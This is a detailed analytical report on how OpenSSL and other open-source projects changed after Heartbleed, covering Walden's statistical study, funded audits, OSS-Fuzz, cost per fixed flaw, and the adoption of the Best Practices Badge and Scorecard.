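Before Heartbleed, 51 people had written commits to OpenSSL, and afterwards 554 did. This tenfold rise overstates the change, since 331 of the 554 made only one commit. The monthly number of contributors, which tripled from 7 to 21, is a fairer measure, though part of that increase may reflect a change in how authorship was recorded. Outsiders used to send their patches by email, and a maintainer who added one could have been recorded as its author. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL moved its development to GitHub, which makes it easy to credit the outsider.

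Before the changes that followed Heartbleed, OpenSSL met 62% of the requirements for the Best Practices Badge. It earned the badge in February 2016, after the team encrypted its website, published a process for reporting vulnerabilities and set up continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests the software as developers change it. The badge is an awkward measure of the CII's success, because the CII wrote the criteria and paid some of the people who met them. But Walden confirmed by hand years later that OpenSSL was still following the practices, although nobody had updated its badge application since 2016.

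### Why the number of reported flaws went up

OpenSSL published about 4 vulnerabilities a year before 2014, 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, and 7 a year from 2017 to 2019. The count is a poor measure of the library's safety, because it rose about sevenfold while people were repairing the code.

The number of flaws reported depends on how many exist and how hard people look for them. Suppose a library contains 500 flaws, and a few busy volunteers find and report 0.8% of them each year, or four. If paid staff and curious researchers then start finding 6% a year, reports rise to 30 in the first year and total about 85 over three years, while the number of flaws left in the code falls from 500 to 415.

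The age of the flaws fits this explanation. Only five of the 91 reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so any attacker who found the other 86 first could have exploited them. This is good evidence that the team was clearing a backlog, but much weaker evidence that the new code was safer, because most of the code in those years was old and flaws take time to surface, two years in Heartbleed's case.

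Walden's counts of flaws differ slightly between the text (66 before Heartbleed, 110 after) and a table (64 up to 2013, then 91 and 22). The text probably splits the flaws at the date of the bug and the table by calendar year. If two flaws came out early in 2014, and Heartbleed itself is in neither of the text's groups, both sets of counts add up to the stated total of 177.

The average of four a year is more misleading than this mismatch, because Walden spread 64 flaws over 16 years although OpenSSL only began publishing vulnerabilities in 2002. In the four years before Heartbleed, when hardly anyone was looking for flaws, the average was 7.0 a year. That is almost the same as the 7.3 of 2017 to 2019, when a larger team was testing the code continuously. The average severity, however, fell from 5.5 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale.

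Walden concluded that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security, and suggested that activity and the badge's practices might be better indicators. The evidence for the first point is strong, since a single counterexample is enough to establish it. The second is a guess based on one project, in which activity, practices and security all improved together.

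### How much of this the CII caused

A regression discontinuity in time picks up the effects of everything that changed around the cutoff. In spring 2014, that included front-page publicity, a wave of donations, new volunteers, two rival versions of the library and the CII. The method cannot separate their effects, and Walden, who was studying the "security event", did not try to separate them.

The CII's money cannot explain the first weeks of the revival. Activity in the project began to change immediately after Heartbleed became public on 7 April. The Linux Foundation announced the CII on 24 April, the developers were fixing errors found by Coverity by 5 May, and the Linux Foundation named the first grantees on 29 May. The regression cannot date the jump this precisely, because it fits straight lines through 50 noisy months on each side, and a cutoff in June would probably have given a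 similar result.

Part of the revival may have come before the bug. Ericson noticed that the number of contributors had started to grow slightly before Heartbleed and could not explain why. Walden also estimates that the monthly number of authors was already rising before April 2014, by about one every nine months. Walden's model accounts for a steady rise like that one, but any acceleration just before the cutoff would appear as an effect of Heartbleed.

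The cutoff for the code measures has a different weakness. Walden first identified February 2015 by eye, from plots in which formatting and nesting drop sharply. A test for a jump will find one if the date was chosen because a jump is visible there, so the statistical significance of those two results means little. The jump is real, since a post on OpenSSL's blog confirmed that the team had reformatted the code that month. But the cutoff therefore marks the clean-up itself, and the estimates show how much the code changed when the team cleaned it, not why the team did so.

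Walden did not compare OpenSSL with any other project. Open-source projects in general were moving to GitHub and automating their tests in those years, so OpenSSL would probably have gained some contributors anyway. An encryption library with no comparable bug and no grant would give some idea of how many. Walden planned to compare OpenSSL with GnuTLS and BoringSSL, but BoringSSL is a poor control because Google created it from OpenSSL's code shortly after Heartbleed. It is more useful as a hint about the CII's role. Google and the OpenBSD project, which created the other offshoot, LibreSSL, both began by removing old code, as OpenSSL's own team later did. Alarm about the bug was apparently enough to start a clean-up wherever developers were free to do one.

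OpenSSL was short of such developers, which is the best argument for the CII's importance. The first week of donations brought in about $9,000, mostly from individuals, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. That would not have paid one engineer for long. Donations later grew enough to pay two people, as many as the CII paid, but nobody could have counted on that in April. Other companies also helped. Salz, who helped move the project to GitHub and introduce continuous integration, worked at Akamai, which was not among the 17 backers the Linux Foundation had named by the end of May.

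The CII most plausibly made a difference to the slower work of late 2014 and 2015. It supported the meeting that produced the policies, and it paid half of the full-time staff while the team planned and carried out the clean-up. Its audit added little to the flaw count, since only one published vulnerability is credited to the audit team. The burst of activity in spring 2014 would have happened without the CII, but the clean-up would probably have come later and gone more slowly. Walden's data can't be used to estimate how much later or how much more slowly.

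### The other early grantees

Nobody seems to have repeated Walden's measurements on the Network Time Protocol, OpenSSH or GnuPG, the CII's other early grantees. The public record on those projects is mostly about money and people.

By contrast, the CII's grants for the Network Time Protocol ended with two rival projects instead of one. OpenSSH kept its funding, but it was probably in better health to begin with. It comes from the OpenBSD project, which had enough developers in 2014 to start LibreSSL as well. Any improvement in OpenSSH would therefore be harder to see or to credit to a grant.

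GnuPG most resembled OpenSSL, because a lot of software depended on very few people. Most of the popular email encryption programs used its code. Techdirt's *The World's Email Encryption Software Relies On One Guy* excerpts an article in which a developer of one of them, Enigmail, calls the loss of GnuPG's main developer, Werner Koch, the "one nightmare that we fear". Enigmail had two spare-time developers and about $1,000 a year in donations. The CII's grant paid for Koch's own work, so by itself it could ease his money troubles but not reduce GnuPG's dependence on one person. OpenSSL's grant arrived while a dozen new members were joining the project, which spread the work among more people.

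Four projects are too few to support firm conclusions, and they differed in much besides their grants. Still, within about three years OpenSSL revived and the Network Time Protocol project split, although both had the same funder, so the people around a project probably mattered at least as much as the money.

### OpenSSL from 2020 to 2026

The CII's money for OpenSSL ran out, as everyone had expected. The project tried charging for specific features, which helped but did not bring in reliable income. Since 2020 its income has come mainly from support contracts. In August 2023 it had just over 70 of them, which paid for eight full-time consultants, and it was interviewing for three or four more posts. Customers buy the contracts for technical help, fixes to old versions, or because they need a certificate under FIPS, the US government's standard for encryption products. Marquess's foundation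 was selling support before Heartbleed, so the CII didn't create this business, but its money kept two developers employed while OpenSSL looked for a way to make the business pay.

More staff did not keep the flaw count down. stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* lists 3 vulnerabilities in 2020, 23 in 2023, 18 in 2025, and 68 in 2026 up to 10 November, after AI tools had begun to search the code intensively. These counts need the same caution as the earlier ones, since a jump like this mostly reflects better searching, but the age of the flaws is again informative. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws found by an AI system that the security company AISLE had built, and some of them were decades old. The repairs of 2014 to 2016 and every search since had missed these old flaws, so the counts of 2017 to 2020 were low at least partly because searches missed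 flaws that were already there.

Newer code also has flaws. Of 14 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 in OpenSSL's official list, *Vulnerabilities*, nearly all affect only version 3.0, released in 2021, or later versions. Several are in its support for QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. The sample is small, and people looking for vulnerabilities may prefer to examine new code. Even so, it contrasts sharply with 2014 to 2016, when 5 of 91 flaws were in code written after Heartbleed.

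Two of OpenSSL's heaviest users had already complained about the direction of version 3. Kehrer and Gaynor (2026), who maintain a Python encryption library that had relied on OpenSSL for 12 years, agreed with Walden that the project revived after Heartbleed, but dated the trouble from 2021. In *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography*, they reported that loading one common kind of key became five to eight times slower, and was still three times slower after improvements. They also found the code so convoluted that reading it was "miserable". The developers of HAProxy, a widely used program for distributing web traffic, warned anyone who cared about speed to avoid version 3, according to Feisty Duck's *OpenSSL performance still under scrutiny*.

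OpenSSL has had continuous integration since 2015. Kehrer and Gaynor wrote that these automatic tests caught a critical memory error in version 3.0.4, but the tests crashed only on machines with a certain type of processor, and the developers apparently dismissed the crash as a glitch in the tests. On the day the pair prepared their slides for an October 2025 conference, five of OpenSSL's ten latest commits had failing checks. A project can therefore meet a badge criterion such as "uses continuous integration" for a decade while its developers get used to ignoring the results.

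Kehrer and Gaynor are demanding users who strongly prefer the Rust language, and their judgement of OpenSSL's design is open to dispute. Their claim about staffing is easier to check. They wrote that OpenSSL's two organisations employ more software engineers than work full time on either BoringSSL or LibreSSL, and that both offshoots have avoided the design choices that the two criticise in OpenSSL. Lack of money and staff explains much of the neglect before 2014, but by their account it did not cause any of the problems that came with version 3.

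## Vulnerabilities found by funded audits and fuzzing

OpenSSL has had at least three paid outside audits since Heartbleed, and Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, has tested it since 2016. Of the work the consortia supported, audits and fuzzing remove flaws most directly. OpenSSL's record suggests that fuzzing finds more flaws than audits do, and that an audit's most useful results may be something other than the flaws it finds.

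### What an audit produces

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a four-person nonprofit from Chicago, arranges many of these audits for consortia, companies and governments. It agrees with a project's maintainers on which code to examine and hires a security firm. The firm's engineers often draw up a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. They read the code, run testing tools on it, and record each problem as a "finding", rated from critical down to informational. The maintainers fix or dispute the findings, and OSTIF publishes a report. Seven audits in 2024 took 1,865 hours of expert work, according to OSTIF's *2024 Sovereign Tech Agency Security Audit Impact Report* (2025). That is about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, per project.

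Audit findings range from vulnerabilities that let attackers run their own code to suggestions for checks that aren't strictly needed. Jordan Harband maintains nvm, a tool for switching between versions of Node.js. In OSTIF's review of the year, *2024* (2025), he recalled that some of the auditors' flags "turned out to be nothing" and others mattered more than they first seemed to. The list of findings is also never complete, because the engineers stop when the agreed time runs out, as Trail of Bits' *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (2024) warns.

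NCC Group audited OpenSSL in two phases in 2015, with CII funding. The first phase mostly covered libcrypto, the half of OpenSSL that contains the encryption algorithms, and the second covered the TLS code, where Heartbleed had been. OpenSSL (2016) reported that the auditors found nothing of moderate severity or worse in any released version. OpenSSL did not count much of what the auditors called vulnerabilities, because the flaws were in unreleased code or could be triggered only by a mistake by a programmer using the library. This helps explain why the audit team is credited with just one published vulnerability.

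The auditors' recommendations probably did more good than their findings, though counts of fixed flaws leave out the changes that resulted. OpenSSL's developers had been assembling TLS messages by hand, tracking positions in memory themselves, and the auditors traced one flaw to this habit. The developers then wrote functions that check sizes automatically and converted all of OpenSSL's TLS message-building code to use them. Heartbleed was caused by an unchecked length in this kind of code. The developers also made fuzzing a regular part of the project.

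Two engineers from the French firm Quarkslab spent 60 person-days on OpenSSL 1.1.1, mainly on its random-number generator and its support for the new version of TLS. Quarkslab (2019) reported two problems that let an attacker crash a client program. Walden noted that OpenSSL fixed both before the release, so users of finished versions were never exposed. OSTIF paid for this audit, apparently without consortium money. According to OSTIF, several VPN companies and the search engine DuckDuckGo sponsored another review of the random-number generator. So companies will sometimes pay for a review of a famous library without a consortium, but they are less likely to do so for an obscure one.

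Alpha-Omega funded the next audit, nine weeks of work by Trail of Bits on libcrypto. OpenSSL (2024) listed 24 findings, four of them medium and none more severe, and said that none deserved a CVE. (Trail of Bits' own summary, *OpenSSL* (2023), lists 23.) The auditors added four fuzzers and judged the code well tested. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that researchers have since found a 25-year-old memory error in libcrypto's code for DES, an old cipher. Nine weeks is a short time to audit a library of that size, so the lack of serious findings is weak evidence that few bugs remain.

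### Counting the audits of 2025

OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24 published audits and 231 findings "with security impact", on a budget of $2.8 million. Auditors rated 16 of the findings critical or high, 34 medium, and the other 181 low or informational.

OSTIF's website and annual report differ on the share of findings that maintainers fixed. The share is over 98% according to the website. According to the annual report, maintainers fixed all 50 of the findings rated medium or worse but only 80% of the other 181, which comes to about 195 fixes, or 84%. The discrepancy affects only minor findings, since maintainers fixed everything rated medium or worse in both accounts.

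Results varied widely between projects. OSTIF's *Report on Open Source Security Audits 2024-2025* (2026) lists seven vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from an audit of conda-forge, which distributes scientific software, and two informational issues from an audit of curl's newest networking code. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for both audits. The number of findings alone is a poor measure of the curl audit's value, because curl's code may have been in better shape and the auditors also extended its fuzz tests.

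The smallest of the 60-odd "audits and engagements" that OpenSSF counted in 2025 were "rapid security reviews", a format developed at the Eclipse Foundation in which the reviewer and the project each spend less than a couple of hours. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* lists the database SQLite and the numerical library NumPy among the projects due for one. A two-hour review can show a maintainer what to work on first, but it can't replace 270 hours of reading code. OpenSSF listed 52 fixed vulnerabilities for the year, less than one per engagement.

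### OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing needs far less expert time than an audit, because a computer does the searching. Someone writes a fuzz target, a short program that passes whatever data it receives to one part of the software. OSS-Fuzz builds the latest version of the project, usually every day, and runs the target on Google's machines. The fuzzer alters sample inputs at random, keeps any that reach lines of code no earlier input has reached, and alters those in turn to reach code deeper in the program.

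Many memory errors don't crash a program. Heartbleed, for instance, just returned the wrong data. OSS-Fuzz therefore adds "sanitizers", checks that halt the program as soon as it reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. It sends the maintainers a private report with the input that caused the error, and later reruns that input to confirm the fix. If they don't fix the bug within 90 days, the report becomes public. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) gives the example of FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found a new memory error in FreeType a few hours after the error entered the code, and the maintainer fixed it that same day.

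Google said it had developed OSS-Fuzz over several years with "the Core Infrastructure Initiative community". It is hard to establish how much the CII contributed. Its own grant for fuzzing went to a separate effort, the Fuzzing Project, run by Hanno Böck, who had already found bugs in GnuPG and OpenSSL. Google's engineers ran OSS-Fuzz, and they had been using the same tools on Chrome. Google would probably have built something similar without the CII, though perhaps with less contact with the projects that most needed it.

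OSS-Fuzz's totals are much larger than those of any audit programme. It had found 150 bugs when Google announced it in December 2016. Five months later it had found over 1,000 in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). The latest figures on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, from May 2025, are more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs identified and fixed across 1,000 projects. Walden found 16 OpenSSL vulnerability reports that name the discovery technique. All 16 name fuzzing, and nine of them name OSS-Fuzz. Most reports name no technique, so this doesn't prove that fuzzing found most of OpenSSL's flaws, but OSS-Fuzz's nine is still far more than the CII audit's one.

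The results over time are clearer for OSS-Fuzz than for audits. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second did in 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session and then settled at around 2%. At one session a day, a typical project would learn of a bug in roughly eight sessions a year. The early bugs are a backlog of old flaws. Most of the later bugs are probably new mistakes, since an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues found that recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz detected, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026).

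That makes fuzzing one of the few consortium-era measures that plausibly has a continuing effect on the baseline, since it catches many errors before attackers have had much time to use them. The evidence has considerable limits, however, because Shirai and colleagues counted all bugs equally, serious or trivial, and the projects in OSS-Fuzz are more prominent and probably better run than most.

The service also tests only the code that its fuzz targets reach. The encryption library Mbed TLS grew steadily while the number of lines tested hardly changed. Targets can also break. The OSS-Fuzz set-up for LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, was broken until auditors paid by the German agency repaired it. They increased the code it tested from 1.1 million lines to 2.4 million and fixed 11 issues that OSS-Fuzz had flagged as security problems.

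Sanitizers detect only the kinds of misbehaviour they were written to detect. Log4Shell involved no memory error, since Log4j was doing what its developers had programmed it to do. A week after Log4Shell was disclosed, Google published a post on improving OSS-Fuzz to catch it.

Maintainers have to fix the bugs that fuzzers find, and Google has acknowledged that finding more bugs adds to their workload. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that since July 2026 OSS-Fuzz has attached patches written by an AI agent to some of its reports on C and C++ projects. Google's engineers review each patch during the trial phase.

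### Scanning thousands of projects at once

Alpha-Omega designed its "Omega" half to combine the reach of OSS-Fuzz with some of an auditor's judgement. Omega's scans in 2024 led to about one bug report for every 120 packages, while OSTIF's published audits averaged nearly ten findings each. The comparison is rough, because a finding may be less serious than a reported bug, but it suggests that broad scans missed most of what a careful auditor would notice.

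Projects in OSS-Fuzz had signed up, and each already had a fuzz target, so maintainers expected reports and received an input that reproduced each error. This gave OSS-Fuzz an advantage over Omega, whose analysts had to persuade maintainers who had not asked for reports.

By late 2025 Alpha-Omega was funding a different kind of automation, a tool that maps which functions in a Java program call which others. Maintainers can use it to check whether their software ever uses the faulty part of a dependency and, if it doesn't, tell their users so. The tool saves work on flaws that are already public but doesn't find new ones.

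### GitHub's fund

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund is a useful comparison from outside the consortia, although OpenSSF is one of its partners. The fund gives projects money and puts their maintainers through three weeks of security training. By early 2026 it had given $1.38 million to 138 projects. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* reports 191 new CVEs, along with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys that projects had found and dealt with.

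The programme is almost the reverse of an audit, because maintainers look for flaws in their own code. The CVE total is limited evidence of its effect. Training teaches maintainers to publish CVEs for flaws they might once have fixed quietly, so the count can rise even if they find no more flaws than before. GitHub also did not say how many of the 191 CVEs came from the programme's own work.

### What a fixed flaw costs

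The table below shows funding per fix. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, hosts software for running large online services. Its figures come from OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026). The rows overlap because OSTIF's total for 2025 includes its work for the CNCF and some of its work for the German agency.

| Programme | Money | Fixed flaws | Cost per fix | Cost per fix rated medium or worse |
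|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNCF audits, 2025 | Over $500,000 | About 108 | $4,600 | $13,200 |
| GitHub's fund, to early 2026 | $1.38 million | 191 CVEs | $7,200 | No ratings published |
| German-funded audits, 2024–25 | $642,000 | About 64 | $10,000 | $23,800 |
| All OSTIF audits, 2025 | $2.8 million | 195 to 227 | $12,300 to $14,400 | $56,000 |
| Alpha-Omega, all grants, 2025 | $5.8 million | 52 | $112,000 | No ratings published |

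Audits seem to cost roughly $5,000 to $15,000 per fixed flaw. Alpha-Omega's $112,000 doesn't measure what audits cost, because most of its money has gone on salaries. The other figures also have accounting problems. OSTIF's $2.8 million may include spending on some of the 25 reviews still under way in January 2026. Its eight published CNCF audits list 72 of the 112 findings, so the other 40 presumably come from audits it had not yet published.

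OSTIF's own estimates are lower, at $3,700 per item for 2024 and $3,000 for that year's German-funded audits. The $3,000 figure counts both fixed findings and security tools built or improved as items. The German-funded audits cost $472,000 and led to 50 fixes and more than 100 new or improved tools. Counting only the fixes, the cost is about $9,400 each.

In OSTIF's 2025 figures, severity alone changes the cost by a factor of four or more, yet an average counts a missing check the same as a remote break-in. OSTIF compares its $3,700 figure with IBM's estimate that an average data breach costs $4.88 million. If each fix costs $14,400, audits pay for themselves when about one in 340 fixed flaws would otherwise have led to a breach of that size. That rate may well hold for critical flaws in popular software, but it is much harder to believe for the 181 low or informational findings. Nobody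 has measured it for either group.

Some of the flaws would also have been found anyway. LLVM has been in OSS-Fuzz, the German-funded audits, Alpha-Omega's 2025 audit programme and GitHub's fund, so one programme could easily have paid for a fix that another would have produced a few months later. In that case the funding brings the fix forward by those months, which matters a lot if an attacker was about to find the flaw and hardly at all if the other programme would have found it before any attacker did.

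The larger gap in the evidence is how many flaws remain. Fixing 24 flaws makes a big difference to a library that had 30 and little difference to one that had 500, even if each fix costs the same. One way to estimate the number is to have two teams search the same code independently. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and six are the same, the code probably held about 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50 in total. This method doesn't work for OpenSSL's audits because the teams examined different versions and mostly different parts. According to Shirai and colleagues, Böhme and colleagues have developed a way to estimate the risk from bugs that fuzzing hasn't found, and showed that existing methods badly underestimate it. OSTIF wrote in its report on the 2024 audits that research on the long-term impact of audits would help funders and maintainers understand what they get for their money.

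## How many projects adopted secure practices

OSTIF's 24 audits in 2025 and the 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz cover a tiny part of open-source software. In 2022 npm had about 1.5 million packages and PyPI about 365,000 (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022, *OpenSSF Scorecard*). Since most of these packages will never be audited, the consortia could improve security broadly only by getting ordinary projects to change their habits, for example by reviewing each other's code or publishing where to report a flaw. Their voluntary schemes reached a few thousand projects. GitHub, PyPI and a few other central services reached far more by imposing rules on all their users, and consortium money helped them put some of those rules in place.

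### A badge that projects award themselves

The CII opened its Best Practices Badge to all projects in May 2016, and OpenSSF renamed it in late 2021, according to OpenSSF's *Best Practices Badge Program*. Developers certify their own projects by filling in a free web form. The badge has three levels: passing, silver and gold. *Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) Best Practices Badge in 2019* (Wheeler, 2019) explains how the 66 criteria for the passing level are scored. A project has to meet all 42 of the criteria that say MUST. It can miss any of the ten that say SHOULD if it publishes its reason. The other 14 are suggestions, and a project only has to give an answer for each, on the theory that people don't like admitting they didn't do something.

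Because projects certify themselves, they may exaggerate, and only eight of the 66 criteria require a link to evidence. As partial safeguards, software fills in or corrects some answers, every answer is public, and the Linux Foundation spot-checks entries and can overrule them.

Wheeler, who helps maintain the scheme, wrote that the passing level captures "what well-run projects typically already do". That keeps the criteria realistic, but it also lets a project earn the badge without changing anything. Some projects did make improvements. ZAP's developers greatly improved the security testing tool's automated tests, and OPNFV, a networking project, replaced encryption algorithms that were no longer secure. Most of the other changes Wheeler listed were small, such as encrypting a website or publishing an address for vulnerability reports.

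The table combines figures from Wheeler, BSSw (a website for developers of scientific software) and OpenSSF. The row for May 2022 comes from subtracting the growth BSSw reported for the following year.

| Date | Registered projects | Passing projects | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 1,016 | 105 | 10% |
| March 2019 | 2,178 | 265 | 12% |
| May 2022 | About 4,710 | About 765 | 16% |
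| May 2023 | 5,735 | 1,019 | 18% |
| End of 2024 | 7,680 | 1,544 | 20% |
| 2026 | 12,000 to 13,000 | About 2,500 | About 20% |

The 2026 row is an estimate because two snapshots of the badge site's list, OpenSSF's *11869 Projects* and *12851 Projects*, have different totals, and the 20% comes from Wheeler's *Best Practices Badge Project Graduation paperwork* (2026). Gold badges are much rarer. Three projects had one in March 2019 and around 80 by July 2026, according to Gurudasani's *Civil Infrastructure Platform Achieves OpenSSF Best Practices Gold Badge* (2026).

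The number of passing projects grew by about 160 a year from 2019 to 2022, by 254 in the next year, and by more than 300 a year after that. Alarm over Log4Shell and OpenSSF's growth may explain the acceleration, but adoption was also helped by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which by 2019 required the badge of any project seeking its highest status, "graduated". Developers of packages for R, a statistics language, faced no such rule. In a 2018 survey, 74% said they would be willing to try the badge, but Wheeler named only one R package that had passed by the following March.

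Registrations are a much weaker measure than passes, because anyone can open an entry. The list includes a repository whose owner describes it as a place for throwaway scripts. It also includes an entry for Python that is 15% complete. The account that opened it registered a phone utility and a backup app at about the same time, so its owner probably doesn't work on Python.

In March 2019 another 265 projects had met at least 90% of the criteria without passing. The most common gap was a published way to report vulnerabilities, which 21% of them lacked. Writing one takes minutes, so many projects were probably short of attention more than money. The one big improvement was in website encryption. Its absence was the second most common obstacle in September 2017 but only the tenth in March 2019. Free certificates and changes at hosting services probably account for most of that improvement.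 When the developers of GNU Make applied for the badge, for example, they persuaded Savannah, which hosts their code, to offer encrypted connections to its repositories. Every other project on Savannah could then use them too.

Zahan and colleagues found badges on 1,665 npm packages and 341 PyPI packages, only 0.2% of those they checked in each registry. These counts probably overstate the number of projects with a finished badge. Only about 765 projects anywhere had passed by then, so many of these packages must have shared a repository or had an unfinished badge. However, a project can follow all 66 practices without filling in the form, and the scheme has no information about most of the 99.8% without a badge.

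### How Scorecard rates a project

OpenSSF released Scorecard in November 2020. It scores each project from 0 to 10 on 18 checks, using what is visible in its GitHub repository, so maintainers don't have to do anything. Each check is weighted 10, 7.5, 5 or 2.5, depending on how serious OpenSSF considers the risk. The table gives the share of packages that got at least one point in May 2022, when Zahan and colleagues collected scores for 832,422 npm packages and 191,483 PyPI packages. A "workflow" here is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to build a program.

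| Check | What it looks for | Weight | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous workflow | No workflows through which strangers can run commands | 10 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Vulnerabilities | No known, unfixed flaws | 7.5 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Binary artifacts | No compiled files, which reviewers can't read | 7.5 | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Token permissions | Workflows that can read the code but not change it | 7.5 | 84.4% | 71.7% |
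| Code review | Someone other than the author approves changes | 7.5 | 30.8% | 34.8% |
| Maintained | Activity in the last 90 days | 7.5 | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| Branch protection | Settings that stop people changing the main code unchecked | 7.5 | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Dependency update tool | Dependabot or Renovate, which propose newer versions | 7.5 | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Signed releases | Digital signatures on releases on GitHub | 7.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
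| Pinned dependencies | Exact versions specified for build tools | 5 | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Security policy | A file explaining how to report flaws | 5 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Packaging | Publishing through a GitHub workflow | 5 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Fuzzing | A place in OSS-Fuzz | 5 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Static analysis | A tool that looks for errors without running the code | 5 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Licence | A licence file | 2.5 | 68.6% | 88.0% |
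| Best Practices Badge | Any level of the badge | 2.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Automated tests | Tests that run before a change goes in | 2.5 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Contributors | People from several organisations | 2.5 | Not measured | Not measured |

Scorecard's total is the weighted average

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on check $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If Scorecard can't reach a conclusion on a check, it records −1 and leaves that check out of both sums.

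In 2022 this formula gave an empty repository 5 out of 10. Zahan and colleagues found about 3,000 packages whose repositories were empty. Scorecard gave such a repository 10 on each of the four checks that look for bad patterns (dangerous workflows, binary artifacts, token permissions and pinned dependencies), because it contained none. Five checks were inconclusive and didn't count, and the remaining six gave 0. The weights of the first four checks add up to 30, as do the weights of the last six, so the total was (30 × 10 + 30 × 0) ÷ 60 = 5.

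Empty repositories were rare, but the same error affected any project that didn't use workflows. Of 50 repositories the researchers examined by hand for token permissions, 14 had no workflows and still scored 10. The figures near 100% in the table are therefore very weak evidence of good practice. The OpenSSF developers agreed to fix the problem, and Zahan and Williams (2025) confirmed in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* that they had. Scorecard now records −1 when there is nothing to check. Under the new scoring, about 73% of the npm repositories in their study had no conclusive result for dangerous workflows.

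Other errors make projects look worse than they are. The fuzzing check recognised only OSS-Fuzz. The update check recognised only two products, so a developer who updated everything by hand scored 0 on it. The signing check covered signatures on GitHub, although developers usually publish packages on npm or PyPI. Twelve of 50 projects had put their licence somewhere Scorecard didn't check, and 11 of 50 had a way to report vulnerabilities other than the standard file. Scorecard version 5, released in 2024, splits the 18 checks into 47 smaller ones and lets maintainers add explanations to their results.

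Scorecard did work well where there was something to check. Zahan and colleagues set up a dummy repository with a flawed workflow that copied the title of any incoming bug report into a command. When they filed a bug report with malicious code in the title, GitHub's machine ran the code. Scorecard identified the line at fault. It had found similar patterns in 1,938 npm packages and 508 PyPI packages.

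### Low adoption, and no figures from before the consortia

The checks on code review, branch protection and maintenance are more informative, and most packages failed them. Zahan and Williams repeated the exercise for 146,951 npm repositories, selected from 2.1 million packages. They kept packages that had code on GitHub, their own repository, at least one dependency and at least one other package that depended on them. Of these, 14% had any branch protection, 13.3% counted as maintained, and 24% showed any sign that a second person had reviewed changes.

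Neglect explains only part of this. A sole maintainer has nobody to review their code, and in the 2025 data the number of contributors and the code-review score had a correlation of 0.61, the strongest between any two factors studied. A small package that does one thing correctly may not need a commit every week, so Scorecard can mark finished software as abandoned. But the researchers' manual check in 2022 also found nine packages with several contributors and no code reviews.

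Neither study weighted its adoption figures by use, so a package with one user counts the same as a package with a million. Popular packages probably adopt secure practices more often, in which case the software people run is safer than the typical package.

The differences between the 2022 and 2025 studies can't be interpreted as a trend. For npm, branch protection went from 10.2% to 14%, code review from 30.8% to 24%, maintenance from 13.9% to 13.3%, and licences from 68.6% to 69%. But the 2022 figures count packages, so a large project that publishes 50 packages from one repository counts 50 times, while the 2025 study left such projects out. The scoring also changed. Pinned dependencies fell from 99.8% to 27.9%, almost certainly because of the correction to Scorecard, since npm's developers are unlikely to have abandoned the practice in three years.

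Tracking the same projects over time would solve the sampling problem. OpenSSF's Scorecard scans a large set of repositories every week and publishes the results, so researchers could do such a study from 2020 on. But Scorecard began more than six years after Heartbleed and three months after OpenSSF launched, so its results can't show how projects behaved before the consortia existed. A repository's history can fill part of that gap because it shows when a licence or security policy first appeared, but it doesn't record settings such as branch protection. Nobody can therefore directly measure how far baseline security practices have improved across all projects since 2014.

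A higher score may not mean safer software. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* that packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

### Rules imposed at a single point

Two-factor login is the clearest case of the minimum standard rising. It prevents someone from taking over a maintainer's account with a stolen password alone. In 2019 the badge scheme required it only at the gold level, which three projects in the world had reached. By 2026 the lowest level of the OSPS Baseline, OpenSSF's newer checklist, included a very similar requirement. According to Wheeler (2026), in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*, GitHub made two-factor login compulsory in March 2023, so any project hosted there now meets the requirement automatically.

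GitHub deserves most of the credit for this. The company is a member of OpenSSF, but it applied the rule to its own service and had good commercial reasons to do so. GitHub also owns npm, which in 2022 began requiring two-factor login from the maintainers of its most popular packages. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required it of everyone who publishes there. Amazon Web Services paid for the engineer who ran that rollout, but it did so as a sponsor of the Python Software Foundation, not through Alpha-Omega, so the consortia can't claim much credit for this change either.

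A two-factor rule protects people who log in, but projects increasingly publish through automated workflows, which can't enter a code from a phone. These workflows used to store a long-lived password or key, and anyone who stole it could publish malicious versions. Trusted publishing removes the stored key. A maintainer tells the registry once which repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity, and the registry issues a credential that soon expires. This prevents one common kind of theft, but an attacker who takes over the repository can still publish.

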